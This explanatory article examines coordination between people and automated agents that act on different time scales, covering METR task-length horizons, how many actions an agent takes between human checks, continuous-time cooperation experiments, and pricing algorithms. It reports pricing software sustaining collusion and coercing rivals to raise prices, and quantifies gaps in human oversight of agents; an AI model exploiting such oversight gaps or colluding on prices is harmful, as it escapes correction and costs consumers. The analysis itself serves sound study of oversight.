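# Coordination between people and automated systems that decide on different time scales

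## What does it mean to decide on different time scales?

Coordination across time scales is the problem of getting people, organisations or machines to work together when they act, revise their rules and look ahead at different speeds. The problem is much older than computers. An eighteenth-century admiralty sent its captains orders by letter, and a captain overseas might have to act for months before a reply arrived. Automated systems have widened the gap, because software can make thousands of decisions in the time a person needs to read about one.

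A company might buy its packaging through a software agent. Every second, the agent compares suppliers' prices and places, changes or cancels an order. A purchasing manager reviews the orders at nine each morning, under a procurement policy that the board revises every January. If a supplier starts quoting its price per box instead of per hundred boxes just after Tuesday's review, the agent treats the new figure as a hundredfold discount and keeps buying until the manager sees the orders on Wednesday. The manager can cancel whatever has not shipped. But if the policy sets no ceiling on purchases from one supplier, the board may not add one until January, even though the manager and the board are both keeping to their normal schedules.

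### The quantities that "time horizon" runs together

Writers use "time horizon" for several different quantities, and the packaging company has a separate value for each.

*Reaction lag* is the time one party takes to respond to another's action. The agent responds to a price change within a second, and the manager responds to an order within a day. Some fields have their own names for particular reaction lags. Takeover time is the time a person needs to regain control after an automated system, such as one in a car, signals them to take over. Time-to-review-and-patch, a term for AI agents under human supervision, is the time it takes for an agent's action to be flagged, reviewed by a person and corrected.

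*Update frequency* is how often a party revises its policy, rule or price. Quick reactions can make a low update frequency hard to notice. The purchasing agent responds to the market 86,400 times a day, but it follows the same rule until an engineer installs a new version.

A party's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it considers consequences when making a decision. The agent's software may compare costs only up to the next delivery, while the manager thinks about the quarter's budget.

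The *discount factor*, usually written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², and so on. If u(t) is the payoff in period t and H is the planning horizon, the party values a course of action at

V = u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + … + δᴴu(H).

The formula shows why patience and foresight are separate. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, $100 due in ten weeks is worth about $35 today. A party with the same discount factor but a planning horizon of eight weeks values it at zero. A discount factor also means little without the length of its period. For example, a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and a daily one of about 0.99986 represent the same patience.

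None of these quantities fixes the others, as some illustrative values show:

| Party | Reaction lag | Update frequency | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Under a millisecond | A new version each week | A few milliseconds |
| Household thermostat | About a minute | Never | None |
| Legislature setting fuel tax | Months | Once a year | The next election |
| Legislature setting pension ages | Months | Once in ten years | Several decades |

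A legislature can be equally slow in making two decisions but look far ahead in only one of them. A machine's planning horizon also need not match that of the people it works for. For example, a trading program may belong to a pension fund that plans for payments forty years ahead.

### Task length as a measure of AI ability

In AI research, "time horizon" has taken on another meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% task-completion time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

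METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs the agent six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. This is an average, and the agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

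A task-completion time horizon measures task difficulty. According to METR's page, it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is therefore neither a reaction lag nor a planning horizon. It matters for coordination because it indicates how much work a person can hand over in one instruction, and so how much may happen between human checks.

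That amount has grown quickly. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported that the best measured horizon had risen from about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, to about twelve, for a successor that Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's newest results, from a new round of tests, came out on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

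The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra's twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were that long, and METR later marked all readings above 16 hours on that task set as unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of human time also do not mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and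 validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger reservation is that METR's older tasks had clear goals that a computer could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives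 those internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. A manager can use the work-week figure as a rough guide when delegating well-specified programming, but it is far too long for messier work or for work where failing half the time is unacceptable.

### Counting unchecked actions

The difference in pace between an agent and its supervisor has a size that anyone can compute. An agent that takes *r* actions an hour, under a supervisor who needs *T* hours to respond, takes

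*r* × *T*

actions before the supervisor's correction reaches it. The purchasing agent acts 3,600 times an hour. If a fault begins just after the manager's morning check and the manager stops it at the next one, *T* is 24 and the agent has taken 86,400 unchecked actions. A fault in the yearly policy can run through some 31.5 million.

*T* has to cover the whole delay. If the manager needs two hours to work out what went wrong while the agent keeps ordering, the worst case rises to 26 hours and 93,600 actions. Faults that begin at random moments wait an average of twelve hours for the next check, so the average case is 14 hours and 50,400 actions. If the manager overlooks the fault half the time at each check, the average delay grows by a day, to 38 hours and 136,800 actions. Even this figure assumes that one person can get through a day's orders in a morning, but at this volume the unread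 orders would pile up.

Halving the agent's pace reduces the number of unchecked actions as much as halving the delay, because the two terms multiply. But the time scales differ so much that a modest improvement in how quickly people respond makes little difference. To keep the purchasing agent below 100 unchecked actions, the manager would have to respond within 100 seconds, day and night. An agent that placed one order every 15 minutes would stay below 100 with the existing daily check.

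The product is the number of actions, not the harm they do. Most of the 86,400 may be price comparisons that affect no one, while a single bank transfer can ruin a firm. The count also understates how much an agent does when each action is large. An agent that works on long programming tasks at four times human speed, in line with METR's "several times faster", can do 96 hours of human work between two daily checks. That is more than two working weeks, and it may appear in the log as one completed task.

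### The argument from temporal asymmetry

So far, the manager and the board have kept their habits while the agent ran. In practice, everyone around an automated system adjusts to it, at very different rates. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason that even very capable AI may cooperate badly. They call an AI system "solipsistic" when its designers treat the rest of the world as fixed.

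Trivedi and colleagues begin with the standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, the rewards, and a discount factor. The probabilities and rewards stay the same whatever the system does. The model can therefore include other people's reactions if they always react by the same rule, but not if they change the rule because the system has arrived. Once an AI system is in use, customers, competitors and regulators do change their rules, so the probabilities come to depend on the system's own behaviour, and performance in training is no longer a good guide to performance in use. Trivedi and colleagues add that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete.

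Temporal asymmetry arises because these adaptations take different amounts of time. According to the paper, AI allows changes to models and policies that might take an organisation months to happen in days, while new skills, routines, laws and social norms take weeks, months or years. This claim is about update frequency, one of the quantities above. A person can react to a machine within a second but need a year to learn a better way of working with it.

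Two of the paper's imagined cases show how the mismatch can do damage. In one, competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings, restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. By the end of one Friday evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables. The software has all adapted within hours, while a city council would need months to pass a rule against phantom bookings. In the other case, which develops slowly, junior radiologists learn to read scans with AI annotations and pick up the AI's patterns, while senior colleagues lose practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. A daily check like the purchasing manager's would show nothing unusual, because little changes in any one day.

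Trivedi and colleagues briefly assert the difference in rates, drawing on earlier work about how social norms evolve, but they don't measure it. The direction of the difference is hard to dispute, but its size depends on what is changing. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon, whereas Anthropic took two and a half months to follow one Claude Opus model with the next. Human involvement also slows processes that look automatic. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but restarts, repairs and human review of suspicious runs extend the work to at least one to two weeks.

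### A few terms from game theory

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its terms, the manager of the packaging company is a *principal*, the person or body for whom someone else decides. The purchasing agent is the *delegate*, the person or machine that decides for the principal. A principal's instructions reflect conditions on the day the principal wrote them. Burgess (2026) observes in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that the ideal of direct command belongs to a world of systems that change slowly. This is one reason principals leave fast decisions to a delegate.

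A *leader* is a party whose choice stands while another party, the *follower*, responds to it. A supplier that publishes a price list once a year leads, and the agent that reorders every second follows. The roles can reverse without any change in reaction lag. If the agent's buying rule stays fixed for six months and the supplier works out that rule and adjusts its prices in response, the agent's side leads, although the agent still responds within a second.

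The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard model of a situation in which both sides benefit from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose the supplier can send sound boxes or thin ones, and the company can pay on time or late. If both deal honestly, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets 0. Each side gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So if each side considers only its own gain from a single deal, both cheat and gain 1, though each could have gained 3 if both had been honest.

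In a *repeated game*, the same parties meet again, and each can base its actions on what the other did before. The company can drop a supplier that sent thin boxes, and the supplier can demand cash from a late payer. Whether the threat of such responses keeps both honest depends on how much each values later deals and how much a cheat can gain before the other side responds.

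## Does the ability to react quickly make cooperation easier?

A quick response limits what a cheat can earn. In the packaging example, a supplier that switches to thin boxes gets 5 per delivery instead of 3 until the company notices. The company then responds by paying late, and the supplier gets 1 per delivery. Suppose 100 daily deliveries remain. If the company responds after one delivery, the supplier gains an extra 2 once and then loses 2 on each of the other 99. If the company takes 60 days to respond, cheating is profitable because the supplier gains 120 and loses only 80.

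Quick responses also reduce what a party risks by starting to cooperate. Someone who cooperates with a cheat earns nothing, but a person who can stop within a second loses only a second's earnings. For both reasons, cooperation should be easier between fast parties, and experiments with pairs of people mostly confirm this. But a party's speed deters only its partner. A machine's fast reactions can deter a person from cheating, while the person's slow reactions do little to deter the machine.

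### Sixty-second prisoner's dilemmas

The clearest evidence comes from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas in pairs and were paid for the points they earned. Two players who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each. While one player cheated and the other cooperated, the cheater earned points at a rate of x a minute and the other earned nothing. While both cheated, each earned y a minute. A higher x makes cheating more tempting, and a higher y means players lose less when cooperation breaks down.

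Friedman and Oprea kept every game one minute long and varied how often players could respond. In continuous play, either player could switch at any moment, and the other saw the switch almost at once. In eight-step play, players saw each other's choices only at the end of each 7.5-second step. In one-shot play, they saw them only at the end of the minute. The computer randomly assigned new partners after every game, so players had little chance to build a reputation.

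The table gives the median share of the minute in which both players cooperated after they had played twelve games and their behaviour had settled.

| x (cheating alone) | y (both cheating) | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four sets | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

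The computer also chose each player's first action at random, so most continuous games began with at least one player cheating. In 95% of those games, the pair still reached mutual cooperation, after a median of 2.9 seconds. When a player broke off cooperation, the other typically followed 0.62 seconds later, and the player who cheated first almost never gained as much as a cent. Most breaks were short. In 82% of the breaks that came before the last ten seconds, the player who had broken off cooperation was the one who went back to cooperating. Cooperation usually collapsed only in the final few seconds.

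In a follow-up with x = 18 and y = 4, the same people played games of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps. Cooperation never took hold with two or four steps. With more steps, it rose almost linearly as the steps got shorter, and with one-second steps it came close to the level of continuous play.

### Why cooperation lasts until the final seconds

A standard argument, backward induction, predicts no cooperation in any of these games. Nobody can punish cheating in the last step, so both players should cheat there. But then neither has anything to lose by cheating in the step before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

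To explain why people don't behave this way, Friedman and Oprea adapted an idea that Radner published in 1986. Radner looked at near-equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Suppose that each player cooperates until a time of their own choosing, or until the other cheats, and that both have a reaction lag of τ, measured as a fraction of the game. The best possible plan is to cheat just one lag before the partner does. A player who instead plans to cooperate to the very end misses the extra x − 10 for one lag, and then gets 0 instead of y for another lag. The total loss is at most

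(x + y − 10)τ,

however early the partner cheats. Stopping too early costs more. A player who stops a time z before the partner would have done loses (10 − y)(z − τ), which grows with z.

With x = 18, y = 4 and a lag of 0.6 seconds, τ is about 0.01. A player who plans to cooperate to the end then loses at most 0.12 points, while one who stops halfway with a partner who would have cooperated throughout loses 2.94. With eight steps, τ rises to 0.125, and the loss is at most 1.5 points for planning to cooperate to the end and 2.25 for stopping halfway. If y is also raised to 8, the maximum loss from planning to cooperate to the end is between 1.5 and 2 points, depending on x, while stopping halfway loses only 0.75. Stopping early is then the smaller mistake, and cooperation disappeared in the eight-step games with these payoffs.

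Friedman and Oprea also derived a prediction for the median share of cooperation,

1 − √2 · xτ / (10 − y),

by assuming that players' stopping times spread evenly over the last part of the game. It falls in a straight line as the lag grows, as the follow-up found. For eight steps with x = 18 and y = 4 it gives 47%, against the observed 50%. It does less well with x = 14 and y = 4, where it gives 59% and players managed 75%. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other near-equilibria exist and that they chose this kind partly because it resembled their data, so the follow-up, which varied the lag directly, is the better test.

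Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treated continuous time as the limit of shorter and shorter steps. In that limit, backward induction has no last-but-one moment to start from, because there is always more time between any earlier moment and the end. They limited how many times a player could switch and repeatedly removed every strategy that was sometimes worse than another and never better. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, the only outcome left was full cooperation from start to finish. Other models are less decisive. Bergin and MacLeod (1993), for example, found that almost any outcome at least as good for both players as mutual cheating could be an equilibrium. For automated agents, *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that cooperative equilibria exist if computing takes time and the game lasts for a fixed time instead of a fixed number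 of rounds.

Real players do cheat at the end, which fits Radner's account better than Simon and Stinchcombe's, but they don't learn to do it earlier. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) ran similar games in Bologna, in which players could switch between cooperating and cheating about six times a second. Pairs stopped cooperating an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six 60-second games, and 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five. In experiments with separate rounds, people usually learn to cheat earlier in the game.

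The benefit of speed also seems to be gradual. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) reports an experiment that removed players' natural reaction lags from a game about when to act, then put lags back. Behaviour moved towards the level seen in step-by-step play as the lag grew and towards the continuous ideal as it shrank. Standard theory had predicted that in some settings any lag would return behaviour to the step-by-step level. A party that can't respond instantly may therefore still gain from responding somewhat faster.

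### Pairs with unequal speeds

The players in these experiments were people who reacted at roughly the same speed, and Friedman and Oprea's model uses the same lag for both players. A condition for cooperation between a person and a machine has to treat each party's lag separately.

Suppose cooperation pays each party 10 per unit of time. If one of them cheats, it earns x until its partner reacts, after a lag L, and y for ever after. A payoff at time t counts for e^(−rt) times as much as the same payoff now, so the discount factor for one period is δ = e^(−r). The rate r is higher for an impatient party, and also for one whose relationship may soon end. Cooperating is worth 10/r, and cheating is worth

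[x(1 − e^(−rL)) + y·e^(−rL)] / r.

Cheating therefore does not pay if

e^(−rL) ≥ (x − 10) / (x − y),

which means that the lag can be at most (1/r) · ln[(x − y)/(x − 10)]. The next table applies this to Friedman and Oprea's payoffs. The last column assumes a contract that could end on any day and lasts 30 days on average, with no other discounting, so that r is 1/30 per day.

| x | y | Longest lag that deters cheating | With a 30-day contract |
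|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.92/r | 27 days |
| 18 | 4 | 0.56/r | 17 days |
| 14 | 8 | 0.41/r | 12 days |
| 18 | 8 | 0.22/r | 7 days |

The condition depends on the partner's lag, L, and not on the cheat's, though r is the cheat's rate and may differ from the partner's. Suppose the supplier's software detects a late payment within a second, while the company inspects its boxes once a fortnight. The software makes late payment unprofitable under all four payoff sets. But a supplier that switches to thin boxes just after an inspection has 14 days before the next one, which is long enough to make cheating profitable under both sets with y = 8. The slow human partner is the weak point here, so the company has to inspect more often, and faster software at the supplier would make no difference.

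This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the partner detects the cheating. L is the time from the cheat to the response, so if an agent never notices the cheating, L is unlimited, even if the agent answers messages in milliseconds.

The condition also assumes that cooperation ends for good, whereas Friedman and Oprea's players forgave each other within seconds. If the partner punishes for a time P and then cooperates again, a patient cheat gains (x − 10)L during the lag and loses (10 − y)P during the punishment. To deter cheating, the punishment has to last four times as long as the lag if x = 18 and y = 8, but only two-thirds as long if x = 14 and y = 4.

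Finally, a fast response helps only if the cheat gains gradually and the victim's losses stop when the cheating does. If a supplier can disappear with a prepayment of G, the condition becomes G ≤ (10 − y)/r, which doesn't depend on the lag, so responding faster no longer helps.

Few experiments make one player much slower than the other. The nearest is probably *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022). In some of its repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one player moved first and the other could answer within the same round. In theory, this order does not change the condition for sustaining cooperation, but it raised the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. It made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. Ghidoni and Suetens attribute the rise to reduced uncertainty about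 what the other player will do. A fast answer from one side can evidently help a pair cooperate, but both players were people, and the experiment did not test a gap like that between an agent that acts every second and a manager who checks once a day.

### Where speed is not enough

People may not cooperate even when each can react quickly enough to keep the other from gaining by cheating. In some of Bigoni and colleagues' games, the computer could end play at any moment, after 20 seconds on average. Players each earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both cheated, while a player who cheated alone earned 2. With those payoffs, a player could take almost 14 seconds to respond before cheating became worthwhile for the other. Players who began by cooperating with a cheat and later stopped did so after only 1.6 seconds. Yet the median cooperation rate was 47%, compared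 with 79% when games lasted exactly 20 seconds and about 84% in 60-second games, whether or not players knew when the games would end.

Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low figure to how people learn. Some games with random endings ended before the other player could respond to cheating, so the cheater gained from it. By their calculation, someone who always cheated against a conditional cooperator earned an average of 0.48 points a second in the short random games, but only 0.06 in the fixed 60-second games. Even 0.48 is less than the 1 point a second from mutual cooperation, but players needed more games to find that out. The same could happen between trading partners whose contracts often end without warning.

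Larger groups also cooperate less. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran continuous-time games with two, three, four, six and nine players. They set the payoffs so that cooperation required the same minimum patience at every group size, but it still became rarer as groups grew. Cooperation fell sharply when players could choose any level between none and full, and the researchers take this as a sign that partial cheating escalates. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, four people contributed to a shared fund over ten minutes, and the benefit from continuous time was again weaker than in simpler dilemmas.

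Reacting quickly can make cooperation harder when it requires taking turns. In *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, Zhao (2021) studied pairs who had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. People often alternate between the two when they play in rounds, but continuous play has no rounds to mark whose turn it is. A regular signal that did not affect the payoffs made it much easier for players to coordinate and alternate.

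An older computer simulation seems to contradict the idea that speed helps cooperation. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance placed one cheat in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. Each player periodically copied the most successful player in its neighbourhood. When all the players updated at the same moment, groups of cooperators survived in shifting patterns. When they updated one at a time, as people usually do, the whole grid was cheating within about a hundred generations. Delaying the information that players used led to more cooperation.

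But these simulated players had no memory and could not answer a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. The result is about when strategies spread, whereas Friedman and Oprea measured the effect of a direct response. The result also depends on how the players are connected. Grilo and Correia simulated 10,000 players on several kinds of network in *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation*. They found that updating one player at a time harms cooperation only if the network is highly regular and players copy without error. Even on a regular grid, the average share of cooperators across a range of prisoner's dilemmas fell only from about 18% to 16%.

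### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation benefits the players in these experiments, but it may harm other people. In the early 1990s, a computerised system called ATPCO allowed American airlines to change their fares rapidly and monitor their rivals' fares. The airlines faced a prisoner's dilemma in which cutting a fare attracted extra passengers only until competitors matched it, so the faster competitors could respond, the less an airline gained by cutting. Friedman and Oprea report that, according to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines cooperate to keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

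*Flexibility and Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2013) notes that competition handbooks list frequent interaction among the factors that make collusion easier. This assumes firms can see clearly what their rivals do, and often they can't. A firm that sees only a falling market price may not know whether a competitor is selling more or customers are buying less. If it reacts at once, it may start a price war over a chance dip, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) showed that such mistakes can make collusion impossible in many markets. A purchasing agent that drops an honest supplier over one damaged box makes the same kind of mistake.

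If both effects matter, collusion should be most common at a moderate speed. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) tested this in *Frequency of interaction, communication and collusion* by having pairs of players act as competing firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Collusion was rare at every speed when players could not communicate, but more common at every speed when they could, especially the intermediate one. Fast reactions are therefore most likely to keep prices high when firms can observe each other as directly as the airlines could through ATPCO.

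## When one side updates faster, which side has the advantage?

A quick response deters cheating, but it also makes a party predictable. A seller that changes its prices only on Sundays can set them knowing how a rival that updates hourly will respond, so the slower seller leads and the faster one follows. In ordinary price competition, the follower often gains more than the leader.

### Why the slower side leads

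*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) derives this result for cases in which an organisation uses an algorithm to judge people, and the people adapt to get a better outcome. For example, loan applicants may open extra credit cards to raise the credit scores that a bank relies on. Earlier models assumed that the organisation sets its rule first and that people adapt at once. In this paper's model, people adapt gradually, and the organisation chooses whether to update more or less often than they do.

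Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and the spammers revise their emails once a week, getting past today's filter is of little use to them. Their clicks over the week depend on the filter after it has learned from their new emails. The spammers therefore lead, even though the filter updates far more often, and they should write the emails that produce the retrained filter most favourable to them.

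Zrnic and colleagues cite a similar case from a 2017 study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers for a ride-hailing company logging off together to create an artificial shortage. The tactic worked because the pricing algorithm readily raised fares in response. The drivers then logged back on.

The general argument divides time into periods. The slower side updates once at the start of each period, and the faster side then updates many times. With enough updates, the faster side gets close to its best response before the slower side moves again. If s is the slower side's choice and b(s) is the faster side's best response to it, the slower side should choose s to minimise its loss

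L(s, b(s)).

If both sides moved simultaneously, each side would have to treat the other's choice as fixed. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play converges to the outcome in which the organisation leads if the organisation updates much more slowly than the population, and to the outcome in which the population leads if the organisation updates much faster. They assume that people learn well enough for their average result to approach that of the best single choice they could have made.

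A second theorem shows that in logistic regression, a standard method of sorting cases into two classes, both the organisation and the population do at least as well when the population leads as when the organisation leads. The reason is easier to see in the paper's other case, linear regression. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from one number about each applicant, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the figures are honest, the best weight for that number is 1. If everyone inflates their number by m, the best weight falls to 1/(1 + m²), and the average predicted score is m/(1 + m²).

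Suppose a lender's model gives some weight to a number that applicants can inflate by up to 2. If the lender rarely updates the model, applicants add the full 2 because the weight won't change in response. The lender expects this and sets the weight at only 0.2. If the lender updates constantly, applicants do better by adding 1, because adding 2 would reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.2.

| | Inflation | Weight | Average score | Lender's loss |
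|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss is half the average squared error, excluding noise that no model could remove. When the applicants lead, both sides gain and there is less manipulation. If applicants could add no more than 1, it would make no difference who led. Simulations of logistic regression showed a similar pattern, with a clear gap when people could manipulate their data a lot and none when they could manipulate it only slightly.

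This result assumes that the population acts as one player. A single applicant has almost no effect on the weight, so they could double their own benefit by adding 2 while everyone else adds 1. The restraint that helps both sides therefore requires coordination, which the drivers had but most loan applicants don't.

The faster side may also look further ahead than these models allow. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that several methods for learning how best to lead assume a follower that ignores future rounds. A supplier's software might instead turn down acceptable offers for a while, so that a slow buyer learns to pay more.

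Zrnic and colleagues also warn that if both sides can choose their speed and both prefer to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other. The two sides may then end up not interacting at all.

### Two sellers with unequal speeds

A small example shows who gains. Two sellers offer similar products and have no costs. Each one's sales are

1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price.

A seller whose rival charges p earns the most by charging 0.5 + 0.25p. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444.

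Now suppose that one seller is slow and the other can respond almost immediately. The slow seller knows that the fast one will charge 0.5 + 0.25 times the slow seller's price. The slow seller's sales are therefore 1.25 − 0.875 times its own price, so its most profitable price is 0.714. The fast seller then charges 0.679. The slow seller earns 0.446 and the fast one earns 0.460.

Both sellers gain because the slow one can now raise its price without fearing that the fast one will keep an old, lower price. Both charge higher prices, and buyers buy less in total. The fast seller gains about eight times as much as the slow one because it benefits from the slow seller's higher price and can still undercut it.

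Here the sellers have no reason to compete for the slower position. If they updated at the same speed, each would be back at 0.444. Each would therefore most like to be the faster seller, but would prefer being the slower one to matching its rival's speed.

### Prices at five online retailers

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) found unequal speeds of this kind in practice. They collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Of the five retailers, which they kept anonymous in their results, two could change prices within an hour, one updated daily, and two updated weekly, just after midnight on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next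 three days.

The slower retailers also charged more for identical products. Prices were about 7% higher than the fastest retailer's at the other retailer with hourly updates, 10% higher at the one with daily updates, and 28% and 33% higher at the two with weekly updates. But the weekly retailers might have more loyal customers, so these gaps don't measure the effect of speed.

To estimate that effect, Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the prices and to market shares inferred from Google searches. They then calculated what the five retailers would charge if they all set prices at the same time. Compared with that case, unequal speeds raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and lowered consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4.1%. The fastest retailer's profit rose by 22%, and the weekly retailers' profits rose by about 4%.

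In the model, speed explains little of the price gap between the fastest and slowest retailers. The most expensive weekly retailer would charge 36% more than the fastest even if all five set prices simultaneously. The size of speed's effect is also less certain than its direction, because the 5.2% estimate assumes, among other things, that all five retailers have equal costs and that faster retailers respond to price changes before slower rivals can sell much.

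### A fast seller with a fixed rule

A company can change its prices every minute but keep the rule that sets them for months. Brown and MacKay (2025) analyse this combination in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. In their model, a firm with only a speed advantage is the price follower, and a firm with only a lasting rule is the price leader. A firm with both can push up its rival's price by threatening to undercut it at once, even if the rival cares only about its current profit.

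If the fast seller's software always matches the slow seller's price, the slow seller can't lose customers to its rival by charging more, so it chooses a price of 1, the price the two would set if they colluded. The fast seller can earn even more with a threat. Its software might charge 0.96 as long as the slow seller charges 1.05, and otherwise switch to the price that earns the fast seller the most.

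| Fast seller's behaviour | Slow price | Fast price | Slow profit | Fast profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets price at the same time as its rival | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Chooses its best response | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Always matches | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Threatens to undercut | 1.050 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.542 |

The slow seller accepts 1.05 because its best alternative earns only 0.446. The fast seller earns more than an equal share of the profits of collusion. But this outcome depends on the fast seller keeping its price-matching rule. If it were free to drop the rule, it would respond to a slow price of 1 by cutting its own price to 0.75 and earning 0.563, and a slow seller that expected this would not charge 1.

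### Where the slower side gains more

The fast seller did well in these examples because a higher price from one seller makes a higher price profitable for the other. Leading, as the slow side does, is worth more when the other side's best response is to cut back. Suppose two mines choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 0.333 and earns 0.111. If one fixes its output for a year and the other adjusts every week, the slow mine produces 0.5 and earns 0.125, while the fast one cuts back to 0.25 and earns 0.0625. Both mines would prefer to be the slow one, so the standoff that Zrnic and colleagues warn about could occur here.

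A slower party can gain in this way without any planning. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modelled pairs of species that benefit each other and found that the slower-evolving species tends to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) illustrates this with ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary food. If some ants evolve to leave in search of a better deal, the caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. The faster-evolving species adapts to such pressure sooner.

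Between predators and prey, by contrast, biologists expect faster evolution to help, because a species that falls behind gets eaten or goes hungry. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, found that faster evolution can also be favoured in mutualisms when many individuals take part in each interaction, even if slower evolution wins between two. Bergstrom did not expect natural selection to favour slow evolution in itself. The model is therefore a useful analogy for bargaining between two parties, but not evidence that slow companies or governments generally get better terms.

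### When the first offer wins

Speed can also give a party the lead if its offer settles the matter before anyone else can make one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents representing customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The customers' agents were told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

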